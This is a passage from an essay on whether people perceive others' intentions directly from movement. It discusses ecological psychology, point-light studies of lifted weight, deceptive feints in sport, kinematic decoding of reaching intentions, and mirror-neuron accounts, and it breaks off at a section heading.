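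A perfect metal sphere is an exception, because its shadow has an unusually shallow slope. A sphere 3 cm away produces the same ratio as a cube 4.5 cm away, and the fish misjudged its distance by the predicted 1.5 cm. If they also use this distance to judge size, a sphere should seem to them about a third smaller than it is. The error does little harm in the wild, where perfect metal spheres are rare. Warren takes the error as evidence that the fish rely on the ratio, but it is equally good evidence that the ratio alone doesn't determine the distance. In a tank full of metal spheres, the same fish would often be wrong, even though nothing in its senses or brain had changed.

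People make similar mistakes. Warren and Suzanne Whang asked people whether they could walk straight through a gap without turning their shoulders. If a gap stands on the same ground as the observers, they can use its position below the horizon to see how wide it is relative to their eye height. When the experimenters secretly raised the floor behind a screen, people judged narrower gaps to be passable. They kept using the same ratio, though it no longer gave the right answer.

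### Whether a constraint is a prior under another name

In a sidebar to his article, Warren answers the objection that the rarity of metal spheres is simply a prior. Suppose that one object in ten thousand near the fish is a metal sphere, and that spheres and other objects are otherwise equally likely to produce a given ratio. If the fish meets a ratio that fits both, the probability that the object isn't a sphere is 0.9999. Warren accepts that one could describe specification as a probability close to 1, but he denies that the fish stores the figure of one in ten thousand and reasons from it. A fish can swim without knowing any hydrodynamics because its body is tuned to water, and he thinks its senses are tuned to the electrical properties of its river in the same way.

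It matters whether the constraint is in the world or in the observer. An observer who needs prior knowledge to perceive anything must have got that knowledge without perceiving, and it is hard to say how. A tuned observer needs only a reliable pattern and some penalty for errors. Warren describes a student project in which a simple neural network learned to catch a ball. It learned faster once its visual input correlated above 0.90 with where the ball arrived, and much faster above 0.95.

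The two kinds of observer also go wrong in different ways. If the assumption is a belief, two people in the same surroundings can see the same thing differently, and either can change her mind when told that the surroundings have changed. If half the objects in a fish's tank were metal spheres, an ideal reasoner in the fish's place would lower the probability from 0.9999 to 0.5 and hesitate, but a fish that is merely tuned would keep treating the sphere as an object at 4.5 cm until experience retuned it.

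Neither difference removes the underdetermination, because both kinds of observer still need an environment where misleading cases are rare, as the fish needs a river with few metal spheres. The account moves the problem to the environment, but this works well for the fish, which lives in such a river and judges distances correctly there.

In 1981 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked Gibson's approach, arguing that no laws connect an animal's perceptions with what its surroundings offer it. They accepted that if the light did lawfully specify such things, animals could perceive them directly. But they thought Gibson's followers could save the theory too easily, because whenever someone perceives more than the light specifies at that moment, a Gibsonian can say that a longer look would have specified it. Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied that appealing to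 a longer look isn't arbitrary, because animals move around and look again whenever they need to. They added that specification is an empirical hypothesis, which researchers have to test case by case and can't refute by logic.

Turvey and his colleagues' reply also narrowed what a theory of perception should explain. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted it to explain how someone sees a shape as a man, as the Lone Ranger and as Tonto's best friend. Turvey and his colleagues denied that these examples belong together, because a theory of perception should cover only what the light can specify, and chiefly what guides action. This defends the theory well for distances and surfaces, but it leaves open whether the light can specify an intention, such as wanting to stay sober, as it can a distance of 4.5 cm, or whether an intention is more like being Tonto's best friend, which the light cannot specify.

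There is a reason to think it is more like the friendship. A fish that misjudges distance misses its prey, so evolution and learning can tune its senses. But if the reversed reading of Ruth were true, an observer who took her to want coffee would still predict her behaviour correctly, so neither experience nor natural selection could correct his mistake. Tuning can explain why people are good at anticipating one another, but not, by itself, why they would be right about wants that make no difference to behaviour.

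### From movement to forces

The extension to people began with boxes. Runeson and Frykholm proposed that the kinematics of an event specify its dynamics, meaning the masses, forces and other causes that produce the movement. Lifting shows why this is plausible. Someone who holds a heavy box in front of him has to lean back or he will fall forwards. If his body has mass M, and he holds a box of mass m at a distance d in front of his point of balance, he has to shift his own centre of mass back by

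x = m d / M

A 70 kg man who holds a box 40 cm in front of him must shift back about 2 cm if it weighs 4 kg and about 11 cm if it weighs 19 kg. When he moves, the box also pulls on him as it speeds up and slows down, and he has to adjust his posture more for a heavy box than a light one.

In *Visual perception of lifted weight*, Runeson and Frykholm (1981) filmed people lifting and carrying a box so that only 21 bright patches on the person and the box were visible. Twenty-six observers judged the weight. On average, their estimates rose by 0.87 kg for each extra kilogram in the box, with a standard deviation of 3.8 kg. In a second experiment, observers watched live lifts, and their estimates rose by exactly 1 kg per extra kilogram, with a standard deviation of 3.1 kg. Estimates made by feel rose by 1.20 kg per extra kilogram, with a standard deviation of 2.0 kg. The visual estimates were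 therefore better calibrated than those made by feel, but less consistent.

However, the lean depends on m divided by M, so it gives the weight of the box only relative to the weight of the lifter. Bingham (1987), in *Kinematic Form and Scaling*, noticed that Runeson and Frykholm had helped their observers with this. Before each block of five judgements, they had shown a lift of middling weight and said what the weight was. Bingham filmed people doing one-arm curls while propped against a wall, which removed the lean, and at first gave the nine observers no reference weight. One of the lifters was a woman who could lift 20 pounds at most. When she lifted 10 pounds, the line that best fits the observers' judgements gives about 26. Once they had a reference weight, it gives about 11. (They had also seen the lifts before by then, which may have helped a little.)

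Their estimates of her effort, as a percentage of the most she could lift, stayed the same throughout. They seem to have seen from her movement how hard she was working, but to have needed to know how strong she was to convert that into pounds. This is a small physical version of the problem with wants and planners, because a weak person lifting a light weight can move much like a strong person lifting a heavy one. Even without the reference weight, the observers tended to give higher estimates for heavier weights, and their errors stayed within limits.

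The information also depends on seeing how the person and the object move together. In *Perception of box lifting in a point light display paradigm*, observers judging boxes of 25, 50 and 75 pounds couldn't reliably tell the weights apart when they saw lights only on the lifter or only on the box. *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments* (1992) reports more generally that seeing objects move gives people accurate intuitions about mechanics when only one dimension of information matters, but not when the mechanics are more complicated. So even where physics ties a movement closely to its causes, observers may not be able to use all the information the movement carries about them.

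### From forces to intentions

Two years after the first experiments, Runeson and Frykholm (1983) went much further in *Kinematic specification of dynamics as an informational basis for person-and-action perception*, rejecting the common belief that we have to understand other people from ambiguous signs that anyone can fake. As *Using kinematics to perceive 'invisible' causes* (2025) explains, they counted anything that helps produce a movement as part of its dynamics, including intentions and emotions as well as masses and forces.

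This adds a second step, which physics supports far less. Mechanics connects the mass of a box to how the man holding it leans, whatever he thinks about it. No similar law connects a wish to deceive with any particular movement. An intention moves a body only through forces, and many different intentions can require the same forces. Even if an observer could recover every force in the beer drinker's arm, both columns of the table would still fit them.

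The 1983 experiments differ in how far they test this second step. In one, two people threw a sandbag to six target distances, with reflective markers on the throwers but not on the bag. Observers judged the distances very accurately. But the throwers nearly always threw as far as they meant to, so the result doesn't show whether observers saw the intended distance or the actual one.

An experiment on expectation avoids this difficulty. *Using kinematics to perceive expectations and deception* (2025) describes how Runeson and Frykholm filmed people walking up to a box whose weight they knew, and stopped the film just before the lift. Since no one had lifted the box yet, its weight could affect the movement only through what the person expected. Three observers got every weight right, and two more made one mistake each. This is the best evidence in the series that movement can carry information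 about a mental state. But that information still depends on the person preparing sensibly, because someone who expects a heavy box but is too proud to brace for it will look like someone who expects a light one.

In the deception experiment, people lifted boxes of 6.5, 11.5 and 19 kg, then lifted a 4 kg box as if it had each of those weights. This is mechanically hard. If a 70 kg man leans back far enough for 19 kg while holding only 4 kg, the combined centre of mass of his body and the box will be about 8 cm too close to his heels. He has to lean less or compensate in some other way, and an observer could notice either. As the pretended weight rose, observers detected the pretence more often and gave higher estimates of the pretended weight, while their estimates of the real weight stayed roughly constant.

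The results don't fully support the 2025 summary's conclusion that the kinematics uniquely specify the deception. Observers overestimated the real weight of the faked lifts, so the acting partly worked. They also knew that some lifts would be faked and had to say which. We can also see that someone is pretending a box is heavy without knowing why. He may be practising mime or trying to overcharge us by weight.

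Later work also shows that observers rely on features a lifter can control. Bingham reports that Runeson and Frykholm left lifting speed out of their list of informative properties because a lifter can choose to go slowly, though they noted that slow lifts make a box look heavy. *Perception of kinematic characteristics in the motion of lifted weight* reports an experiment that varied lifting speed, hip angle and the length of a pause. Speed influenced the 15 observers' judgements most.

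Results on disguise are similar. Richardson and Johnston (2005), in *Person Recognition from Dynamic Events*, filmed 50 men with reflective dots on their joints, walking normally and then imitating a 70-year-old. Other people watched pairs of clips, one natural and one disguised, and judged whether both showed the same man. They were right 69.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Richardson and Johnston explain this with Runeson and Frykholm's argument that a change in one cause of a movement can't exactly cancel the effect of another, so an imitator gets some details right and others wrong. But some men disguised themselves well, especially those who changed how they shifted their weight from step to step. In six of the fifteen pairs that showed different men, observers did no better than chance.

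### Feints

Unlike a man faking a heavy lift, who has to hide a force already acting on him, a footballer who means to go left in half a second has no such force to hide. His intention needn't affect his movement until he has to prepare for the turn. After that, he has fewer and fewer options, because his centre of mass can't change direction unless he pushes against the ground. If movement specifies intentions only through forces, observers should be able to see where a player is going only shortly before he turns, and from the parts of his body that produce the turn.

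Studies of sport mostly fit this pattern. Brault, Bideau and colleagues (2012), in *Detecting Deception in Movement*, put rugby players in a virtual game and asked them to judge which way an attacker would finally run. Experts did better than novices. The experts' judgements followed the attacker's centre of mass, while the novices' followed the turn of his upper body and the placing of his outside foot, both of which he can use to mislead. Panten, Loffing and colleagues (2019), in *Extending Research on Deception in Sport*, review an experiment in which footballers taking a penalty pretended to shoot to one side and shot to the other. The lower body showed the true direction close to the moment of contact, while the misleading movements came earlier, in parts of the body further from the ball.

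Panten and colleagues also describe skilled handball players who can throw to the same target in several ways, and to different parts of the goal with a similar movement. While two throws to different parts of the goal look alike, neither specifies its target. A goalkeeper who waits until they differ may be too late to save the ball.

Feints fool experts as well as beginners. *Deceptive Body Movements Reverse Spatial Cueing in Soccer* studied the step-over, in which a player moves a foot over the ball as if to take it one way and then goes the other. The feint often led both stronger and weaker players to predict the wrong direction, although the stronger ones made fewer errors. In a second task, participants only had to respond to a target on one side of the screen and ignore the player. They still misread his movement quickly and automatically, and it affected their response times by about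 as much in both groups.

Experience can even make people easier to deceive. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* describes an experiment in which boxers used a joystick to respond to attacks and openings on video, but were supposed to ignore feints. Experts responded to 47% of the feints, intermediate boxers to 30% and beginners to 23%, probably because the experts had learned to react to the first signs of a punch, which a feint copies. In other sports, experts do better. *Brain regions concerned with the identification of deceptive soccer moves* notes that very skilled players often wait longer than novices when an opponent may be bluffing, and are more accurate as a result.

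Ecological psychologists can reply that observers' mistakes don't show that the information is missing, since the observers may have picked up the wrong variable. That fairly describes the rugby novices. *Deception Detection in Action* (Cañal-Bruland, 2017) reports a similar result in basketball, where experts could identify fake passes from moving points of light and novices did no better than chance. But the reply doesn't help with the handball throws, where the movements themselves are similar, and it doesn't explain what makes a feint convincing. *The kinematics of false intent Conveyed by deceptive sidestep actions* (Warren-Westgate, Jackson and Hiley) points out that the honest and deceptive signals found in earlier rugby research were the ones that helped observers detect deception, not the ones that fooled them.

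### Goalkeepers who suspect too much

Some experts make the opposite mistake and see deception where there is none. *How to Trick Your Opponent* describes a study in which 25 handball goalkeepers, 50 outfield players and 50 novices judged whether penalty throws were real or fake. Goalkeepers and outfield players told them apart equally well, and better than novices. But the goalkeepers, unlike the other two groups, called too many throws fake. The researchers suggested that being fooled is worse for a goalkeeper than being too suspicious.

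*Stepovers and Signal Detection* criticises earlier research for scoring accuracy on real and fake moves separately, which can mistake a readiness to suspect fakes for skill at detecting them. Suppose two goalkeepers can distinguish real throws from fakes equally well. On a standard model of such judgements, one might detect 69% of fakes and wrongly suspect 31% of real throws, while the other, who is readier to suspect a fake, might detect 84% and wrongly suspect 50%. If only the fakes were scored, the second goalkeeper would seem better at reading movement.

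How suspicious should a goalkeeper be? To keep his expected losses as low as possible, he should call a throw fake whenever

P(movement | fake) / P(movement | real) > [P(real) × cost of a false suspicion] / [P(fake) × cost of being fooled]

The left side depends on the throw, while the right side depends on how often opponents feint and how serious each mistake is, neither of which the goalkeeper can see in the movement. If the movement specified the thrower's intention and the goalkeeper picked this up, the left side would be either zero or infinite and the right side wouldn't matter. So if a goalkeeper gains from being suspicious, the movements he sees must, as far as he can tell, fit both intentions.

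Cañal-Bruland cites initial evidence that knowledge of how likely deception is can bias people's judgements of whether a movement is deceptive. From preliminary findings, he hypothesises that this knowledge changes how readily they judge a movement deceptive rather than how well they perceive it. If he is right, the prior in these cases affects judgement rather than perception itself, whereas Gallagher and Varga hold that culture influences perception itself.

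Feints also differ from metal spheres in that people invent them to fool one another, whereas nobody puts metal spheres in rivers to fool fish. The more an opponent relies on a pattern of movement, the more there is to gain by faking it. A constraint on how people move is therefore less secure than a constraint on what lies in a river, because it holds only while few people benefit from breaking it. That condition is often met. The man reaching for a beer in his own kitchen has no one to deceive, so an observer tuned to ordinary reaching will rarely be wrong about where his hand is going.

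### A Gibsonian programme for perceiving people

Meyer and Baggs (2025) argue in *Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian* that defenders of direct perception have spent too much time attacking theories of inference and too little finding out what people perceive. They want researchers to look for the patterns that specify social facts, as von der Emde did for distance. They think this search could include emotions, which they treat as wholes, like a melody that stays the same when played in a different key.

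One of Meyer and Baggs's starting points is a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle. Viewers readily describe the shapes as having personalities and goals. Meyer and Baggs ask which features of the motion produce this impression, and they describe later experiments that partly answer the question. People were quicker to notice a change in a shape that had just altered its course without hitting anything, which suggests that self-propelled movement attracts attention automatically. But the shapes have no goals, and an animator produced motion that would normally come from an animal. So experiments like these can identify motion that makes people see a goal without showing that only a goal could produce it.

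Meyer and Baggs also draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that an action is intentional only under some descriptions. Someone eating a cookie may be satisfying her hunger, stealing a colleague's dessert and increasing the national demand for cookies, all with the same bites. Her action is intentional under the description that would give her reason for acting if someone asked her why. Meyer and Baggs like this account because it places the intention in the action rather than in a hidden event before it. But it also restates the underdetermination problem, because the bites fit every description. To find out which one gives her reason, we have to ask her or know something about her besides how she is eating.

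Their main evidence is a 2010 study by Paul Morris and David Lewis of footballers who dive, pretending that an opponent has fouled them. The players were acting on instructions, so the researchers knew which falls were genuine. Observers largely agreed about which falls were faked, and they were mostly right. The available clues included a player falling some time after the tackle, rolling further than the tackle could have sent him, or clutching his face after a blow to the chest.

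The extra roll is mechanical evidence that the player added some force of his own. To see that he wants a free kick, an observer also has to know the rules of football. At a school for stunt performers, the same fall would be a well-performed exercise. The study therefore supports the step from movement to forces and shows how much the step from forces to goals depends on the observer's knowledge.

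Meyer and Baggs recommend that researchers who haven't found the perceptual basis of some social judgement assume they haven't looked hard enough. This is sensible advice for a laboratory, and it worked with the electric fish. But it comes close to the easy escape that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn if it is used as a reason to believe that the basis exists, because no failed search could ever count against it. Meyer and Baggs acknowledge that the difficult work of identifying the variables is still to be done, and that their approach depends on whether such variables exist and whether social animals use them.

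Good candidates for variables that specify lifted weight include the angle of the lean and the size of each adjustment relative to the acceleration of the box. Meyer and Baggs don't propose a variable that specifies wanting to stay sober. It would have to occur in the movements of men who want to stay sober and never in the movements of men who don't, however well or badly each man acts on what he wants.

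## Experiments on reading intentions from reaching and grasping

Psychologists have looked for the variables that distinguish simpler intentions, such as reaching for a bottle to drink from it and reaching for it to pour. The two reaches differ, and observers can use some of the differences to tell the intentions apart. But when they see an ordinary mix of reaches, they often do no better than guessing. Almost all of this research is about what someone will do next with an object, a much narrower question than what the person wants.

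### Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde

Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, criticised the idea that we understand other people by simulating their movements. In their version of Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, the two men make exactly the same movements with the scalpel. An observer who simulated the movements perfectly would know that the man means to cut, but not whether he means to heal or to hurt. *Perceiving what you intend to do from what you do* gives the general form of the argument: one motor intention can serve several social intentions, so recognising the motor intention doesn't reveal the social one.

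Ansuini and colleagues reply that Jekyll and Hyde would not make the same movements, because intentions affect how people move. People place their thumb and index finger higher on a bottle to pour from it than just to lift it. They also open their fingers wider, and close them more slowly, to pass an object to someone than to move it themselves. *Perceiving what you intend to do from what you do* adds that people exaggerate their movements when they have a social intention. Ansuini and colleagues conclude from findings like these that observers predict actions mainly from movement, not context.

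They are right that Jacob and Jeannerod only assumed that the movements would be identical. But intentions probably affect grasping because they change the movement that comes next, which suggests that the effect will stop when the next movement is the same. Someone who is about to pour has to tilt the bottle, so it helps to grasp it in a way that makes tilting easy. If Jekyll and Hyde are both about to make the same incision, they have no such reason to pick up the scalpel differently.

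Hyde's tension or excitement might still reveal his intention, but a junior surgeon may be tense too. To tell them apart, an observer would need a linking assumption about how cruelty affects a reach, and experiments with bottles don't provide one.

### Measuring the reach and the observer separately

If observers can't tell what someone is about to do, either the movement doesn't carry the information or they fail to use it. Becchio and colleagues propose four steps to separate these possibilities:

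1. Record movements made with known intentions, and test whether a classifier can recover the intentions from the measurements. This tests encoding.
2. Show people films of the same movements, stopped before the outcome is visible, and ask them to judge the intention. This tests readout.
3. Find out which features of the movements predict the observers' answers.
4. Show movements with more or less of those features, and see whether the answers change as expected.

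The score of 0.79 mentioned earlier comes from the first step, where guessing among four intentions would have scored 0.25. This is good evidence of encoding, but Becchio and colleagues use "information" in the ecological sense of specification. Because the classifier mislabels about one movement in five, its results show a strong correlation between movement and intention, which is less than the specification Runeson and Frykholm claimed for movement in general.

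In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) asked 17 people to reach for a glass bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a small glass. Cameras tracked 20 markers on each person's hand, and the researchers calculated 16 measures of the hand's position and shape at ten points during the reach. A classifier correctly identified the intention for 92.3% of the movements left out of its training.

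They then divided 512 filmed reaches into halves and showed selections from them to new groups of people. Each film stopped when the fingers touched the bottle. The score in the table is the probability that an observer rates a randomly chosen drinking reach as more likely to be for drinking than a randomly chosen pouring reach, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Reaches shown | Observers | Result |
|---|---|---|
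| The 100 most typical in the first half | 18 | Score of 0.61, better than guessing |
| All 256 in the first half | 17 | Score of 0.53 and 52% correct, no better than guessing |
| 100 from the second half, chosen to suit observers | 17 | 68% correct, better than guessing |

To choose the films for the last row, Cavallo and colleagues predicted the first group's answers with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the movement. Wrist height mattered most. If the wrist was below about 14 cm when the reach was 70% complete, and the back of the hand was angled in a certain way, observers tended to answer "pour". If the wrist was higher and further to one side, they tended to answer "drink".

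The researchers then picked the 100 reaches for which the tree's predicted answers were most likely to be correct. It predicted that observers would get 69.7% right, and they got 67.7%. Because the prediction was for new people watching new films, this is good evidence that observers use these features or others closely tied to them. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports a similar result. Observers correctly identified 74% of drinking reaches and 73% of pouring reaches, close to what a tree had predicted.

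But the researchers chose films on which the observers' own rule would work, so 68% is not an estimate of how well people read intentions in general. If observers would have got 52% right on the whole second half, as they did on the first, they would have got only about 42% right on the 156 films left out. Choosing the films least suited to that rule could presumably have made observers look reliably bad at the same task.

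### What the definition of "direct" measures

Becchio and colleagues' definition of direct perception concerns what observers will perceive, not whether they are right. The second row of the table is a real example of the difficulty with this definition. When observers watched all 256 reaches, the tree's predictions for each film correlated at 0.57 with how often observers judged that film correctly, so the tree predicted their mistakes as well as their successes. By the definition, these observers perceived intentions directly to some degree, although they were right only about half the time.

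One defence of the definition is that perception can be direct without being correct. People see a straight stick in water as bent without reasoning their way to it. The definition also makes directness measurable, which the philosophical versions don't. But if direct perception can be wrong, showing that people perceive intentions directly doesn't show that the movement is enough to identify the intention.

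*The visible face of intention* makes a similar mistake about a famous quarrel in which Ludwig Wittgenstein picked up a poker, either to threaten Karl Popper or to emphasise what he was saying. The article concludes from Popper's account that the way Wittgenstein brandished the poker clearly betrayed his intention. But Popper's account is evidence of what Popper saw, and he could have given it just as confidently if he had mistaken Wittgenstein's emphasis for a threat.

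### Does a reach bring the intention to mind?

An observer who has to choose between "drink" and "pour" might go by the height of the wrist alone, without thinking about the person's intention. Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (*Kinematic priming of action predictions*, 2023) tried to rule this out with a task that didn't require anyone to judge the reach. Twenty people watched a film of a reach, then saw a photograph of a man either drinking or pouring and pressed a button to indicate which. The photograph was unambiguous, so they could have ignored the film.

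Participants responded faster when the photograph matched the reach. Their first glance at the photograph, about a fifth of a second after it appeared, was also more likely to land on the relevant part, such as the mouth and bottle if the man was drinking. An hour later, the same people watched the reaches again and judged whether each was for drinking or pouring. The better a person read a reach in this second task, the more that reach had sped up or slowed down their response to the photograph. Reaches they couldn't read had no detectable effect. The amount of information the classifier found in a reach made no difference, so the effect depended on readout rather than encoding.

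Scaliti and colleagues take this as evidence that seeing a reach activates a representation of the intention behind it. The results show that people use the information without being asked to. However, the photograph matched the reach on 75% of trials, so participants had a reason to attend to the film and a chance to learn from it. Someone who learned during the session that a high wrist usually came before a photograph of drinking would respond faster on matching trials, whether or not they thought of anyone as intending to drink. The same learning could have helped them in the second task, which used the same films. If only half the photographs matched, participants could not learn this association during the session.

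In the encoding analysis, the classifier sorted all 60 films correctly, and Scaliti and colleagues conclude that the movements fully specified the intention. But they started with 64 features, and a classifier of this kind with more features than films can usually sort them perfectly whatever the labels are. They guarded against this by penalising the use of many features, and the classifier still did much better than chance on films left out of its training. That supports the claim that the intention was strongly encoded in these films. But the researchers had selected the films so that observers would get about 75% right, so the result doesn't show that reaches in general specify what comes next.

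### Why other observers fail

In *To eat or not to eat?*, Naish, Reader and colleagues (2013) found that people move differently when they reach for something to eat it than when they reach to place it somewhere, but observers couldn't predict which would happen until after the grasp was complete. Becchio and colleagues object that Naish and colleagues measured the differences in 17 people, then filmed three others for the observers to watch without checking that these three moved differently too. The objection is fair. The observers may have had nothing to detect, so the study can't show whether observers are poor at reading intentions from reaches.

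Most of these films show an arm from the side, which is rarely how we see someone at a table. For *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (2021), Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius filmed four people from across a table as they reached for a cup to drink from it or move it. The films showed the whole upper body, the cups varied, and the actors wore hats so that their eyes didn't reveal where the cup was going. In the laboratory, 30 observers had a median accuracy of 50.8%, which was only very weak evidence that they could tell the two intentions apart. In a larger online experiment, observers averaged 46.9%, and the data were about 25 times as probable if they were no better than chance as if they were better.

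That second average is about three standard errors below 50%, which guessing would rarely produce. The statistical test was only for performance above chance, so this result didn't count as a finding. It could be an accident, or observers may have noticed a real difference between the reaches and interpreted it the wrong way round. Rutkowska and colleagues didn't measure the movements, so they can't distinguish this misreading from other explanations, or say whether the films contained enough information for anyone to do better.

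Viewpoint probably doesn't explain the poor results. Rutkowska and colleagues report that observers in the study by Naish and colleagues did best when they saw the reach from the front, less well from the side and worst from above. If so, a view from across the table should have helped.

Variation between reaches is a better explanation, and it can reconcile much of this evidence. *Doing It Your Way* reports that people reach for a bottle in several distinct styles even when they intend the same thing. Reaches to pour fell into three groups (44%, 32% and 24%), reaches to drink also fell into three, and reaches to place the bottle in a box fell into two. Suppose an observer expects a low wrist before pouring, but one style of pouring involves a high wrist. She will recognise the intention to pour only when the wrist is low. A study that shows only typical reaches will then find that observers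 can read intentions, while one that shows every style may find that they can't.

This fits the result when Cavallo and colleagues mixed the 100 typical reaches with 156 others. Observers read the typical ones about as well as the first group had, so the poor overall result came from the others. It also fits older studies that Becchio and colleagues review. People could tell cooperative reaches from competitive ones even when they saw only a few moving points of light, but they did no better than chance at telling cooperative reaches from individual ones. The films were a random selection from a larger set, so they may have contained less of the difference the researchers had measured.

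Strangers on film may also be the hardest people to read. A friend who has watched the man at the kitchen table pour hundreds of drinks could learn his particular way of doing it. The skill seems likely to work well between people who know each other, but these experiments don't test that.

### When encoding and readout come apart

In the 2018 proposal, a mental state is visible to the extent that the behaviour carries information about it and observers use that information. Becchio, Pullar and colleagues, in *Kinematic coding* (2024), develop this into a framework that also measures whether observers use the information correctly. For two intentions, the simplest version estimates the probability that a reach with measurements K is for pouring as

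P(pour | K) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β · K + β₀)))

β is a list of weights, one for each feature of the movement, and β · K is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The number β₀ doesn't depend on the movement. Researchers fit the formula once to what people went on to do, which gives the weights that describe encoding, and again to what an observer thought they would do, which gives the weights that describe readout.

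Comparing the two sets shows how an observer goes wrong. She may be insensitive to the movement, so that her answers don't depend on it at all. She may give weight to features that carry no information. Or she may use the right features but give their weights the wrong sign, so that she takes a high wrist to mean pouring when it means drinking. The framework also measures how often a movement carries the right information and the observer reads it correctly, which the earlier definition of "direct" left out.

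The term β₀ is a prior, and Becchio and colleagues suggest using such a term to represent what the context makes likely. Suppose a man is three times as likely to reach in a certain way when he is going to pour as when he is going to drink. If there is an empty glass beside the bottle and an observer already thinks pouring is four times as likely as drinking, seeing this reach raises the odds to twelve to one for pouring. If there is no glass and the observer starts at four to one for drinking, the same reach leaves the odds at four to three for drinking. The same movement therefore leads to different best guesses about his intention, which is the test for whether the underdetermination problem has been relocated.

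Context can also change which intention a feature of a movement indicates. *Age-related differences in the weighting of kinematic and contextual information* describes films of people reaching for pastries either to eat them or to move them. When the pastry was a large krapfen on a plate, the actor used the whole hand to eat it and a precision grip to move the plate. When the pastries were small cream puffs in a bowl, the grips were reversed. An observer who relied only on the rule that a whole-hand grip means eating would therefore misjudge the actor's intention with the cream puffs.

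The weights may also depend on the observer. *Kinematic coding* describes a study by Montobbio and colleagues in which autistic and non-autistic people each tended to use the features that carry information about intention in their own group's movements. This suggests that observers assume people move in a certain way, and that this assumption fits some people better than others. The study doesn't settle whether observers learned the assumption from their own movements or from watching people like them.

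Birmpas, O'Reilly and Delis (2025) welcome the framework in their commentary *Integrative sensorimotor coding and the neurophysiology of intent*, and propose extending it to muscle and brain activity. They want to add observers to experiments in which people lift objects to judge their weight, to find out what the observers can learn from the lifters' movements. They also cite research in which the movements of psychiatric patients and the people they were talking to were associated with the patients' feelings and treatment outcomes, in ways an observer might not consciously notice. This would widen the range of states that movement carries information about, but subtler signals give less support to the idea that we ordinarily see the state in the movement.

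### The effect of a short list

In the study by Cavallo and colleagues, the words "drink" and "pour" appeared on the screen before every film, so the experimenters had ruled out all but two intentions before the observer saw any movement. Without such a list, someone watching a man reach for a bottle in a kitchen has to allow that he might be going to drink, pour, pass the bottle, put it away, check the label or wipe up a spill underneath it.

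To see how much this matters, suppose there are n possible intentions, all equally likely beforehand, and that each reach is r times as probable under the person's real intention as under any of the others. By Bayes' rule, an observer who uses this evidence perfectly will be right with probability

r / (r + n − 1)

The table compares an observer with r = 2 and a classifier with r = 12. The observer's accuracy is about what people achieved on the films chosen to suit them, and the classifier's is 92% with two options.

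| Possible intentions | Guessing | Observer (r = 2) | Classifier (r = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 18% | 57% |
| 30 | 3% | 6% | 29% |

The evidence is equally strong in every row, but accuracy falls because there are more ways to be wrong. The 80% for four options is close to the 0.79 that a real classifier scored, though this may be partly luck, since real intentions aren't all equally easy to tell apart.

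Scaliti and colleagues expect their method to extend to three or four options. They suggest that when there are more, people use context to shorten the list before using movement to choose from it. This is plausible, but the short list then comes from what the observer knows about the situation. At a dinner table, for example, knowledge of dinners may leave only two or three serious possibilities.

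Adding options weakens the evidence but doesn't eliminate it. If r is 2 and the observer sees five independent reaches made with the same intention, the odds between any two options rise to 32 to 1. But if two intentions lead to the same movement, r is 1 between them, and seeing more reaches doesn't help to tell them apart. This may be true of pouring a drink to welcome a guest and pouring it to get him drunk, or of Jekyll's and Hyde's reaches for the scalpel. The experiments avoid such pairs by comparing intentions that lead to different next movements.

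These experiments also keep the further intention almost constant. Everyone who reached for the bottle was a volunteer following instructions, with no reason to hide what came next. The films that Scaliti and colleagues used came from sessions in which 17 people each drank from the bottle 20 times and poured from it 20 times, in runs of ten, while an assistant refilled it. These people presumably drank and poured because a researcher had asked them to. An observer who identified every reach correctly would still have been wrong to conclude that the drinkers were thirsty.

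## Brain recordings and the idea that observers mirror goals

An observer who knows what his own reaches are for might use that knowledge to work out what other people's reaches are for. In the early 1990s, neuroscientists found brain cells in macaque monkeys that seemed suited to this. These mirror neurons fire when a monkey grasps a piece of food and when it watches someone else grasp one. The first ones were in area F5 of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. Later studies found more in the parietal cortex, further back in the brain. Many researchers took them to be the mechanism behind motor resonance.

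### Direct matching and its premises

*Action mirroring and action understanding* (Csibra, 2007) describes direct matching as a process in which seeing an action activates the observer's own motor programme for it, without the observer first interpreting the action. The observer knows what that programme achieves when he runs it himself, so he knows the goal of the action he is watching. When the friend sees the man's hand close on the beer, the friend's own programme for grasping bottles becomes active. The friend grasps bottles in order to drink, so he thinks the man is about to drink.

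The last step depends on the premise that the man's goals are linked to his movements in the same way as the friend's. If the friend gave up alcohol years ago and picks up beer bottles only to clear them away, his motor system could copy the reach perfectly and still lead him to attribute the wrong goal to the man. Even if the two men are alike in this respect, the copy identifies a goal only if the movement serves just one.

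In 2015 the psychologist Caroline Catmur set out four conditions that a direct-perception account has to meet. Tidoni and Candidi (2016), in *Understanding intentions from actions*, restate them:

1. The sight of an action activates only one motor programme in the observer, and it matches the action.
2. That programme corresponds one-to-one with an intention of the observer's own.
3. The observer and the actor link programmes to intentions in the same way.
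4. Activating the programme automatically activates the intention, without any higher-level inference.

Catmur judged that the evidence supported only two of the four and concluded that the evidence did not support the direct-perception account. She accepted that mirror neurons may help with lower-level perception of actions.

Tidoni and Candidi think some of these conditions are too strict, because people never make exactly the same movement twice, one intention can lead to different motor programmes, and observers differ in how well they tell movements apart. They suggest that context helps an observer form a hypothesis about the intention, which the motor system then tests. This is a sensible account of how the brain might work, but it gives up the part of direct matching that would have dealt with underdetermination. The difficulty arises when a single programme serves several intentions,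 and on their account context has to help distinguish them. Several programmes for one intention would not cause this difficulty, because an observer could still identify the intention from any of them.

### Whether the goal comes before the mirroring

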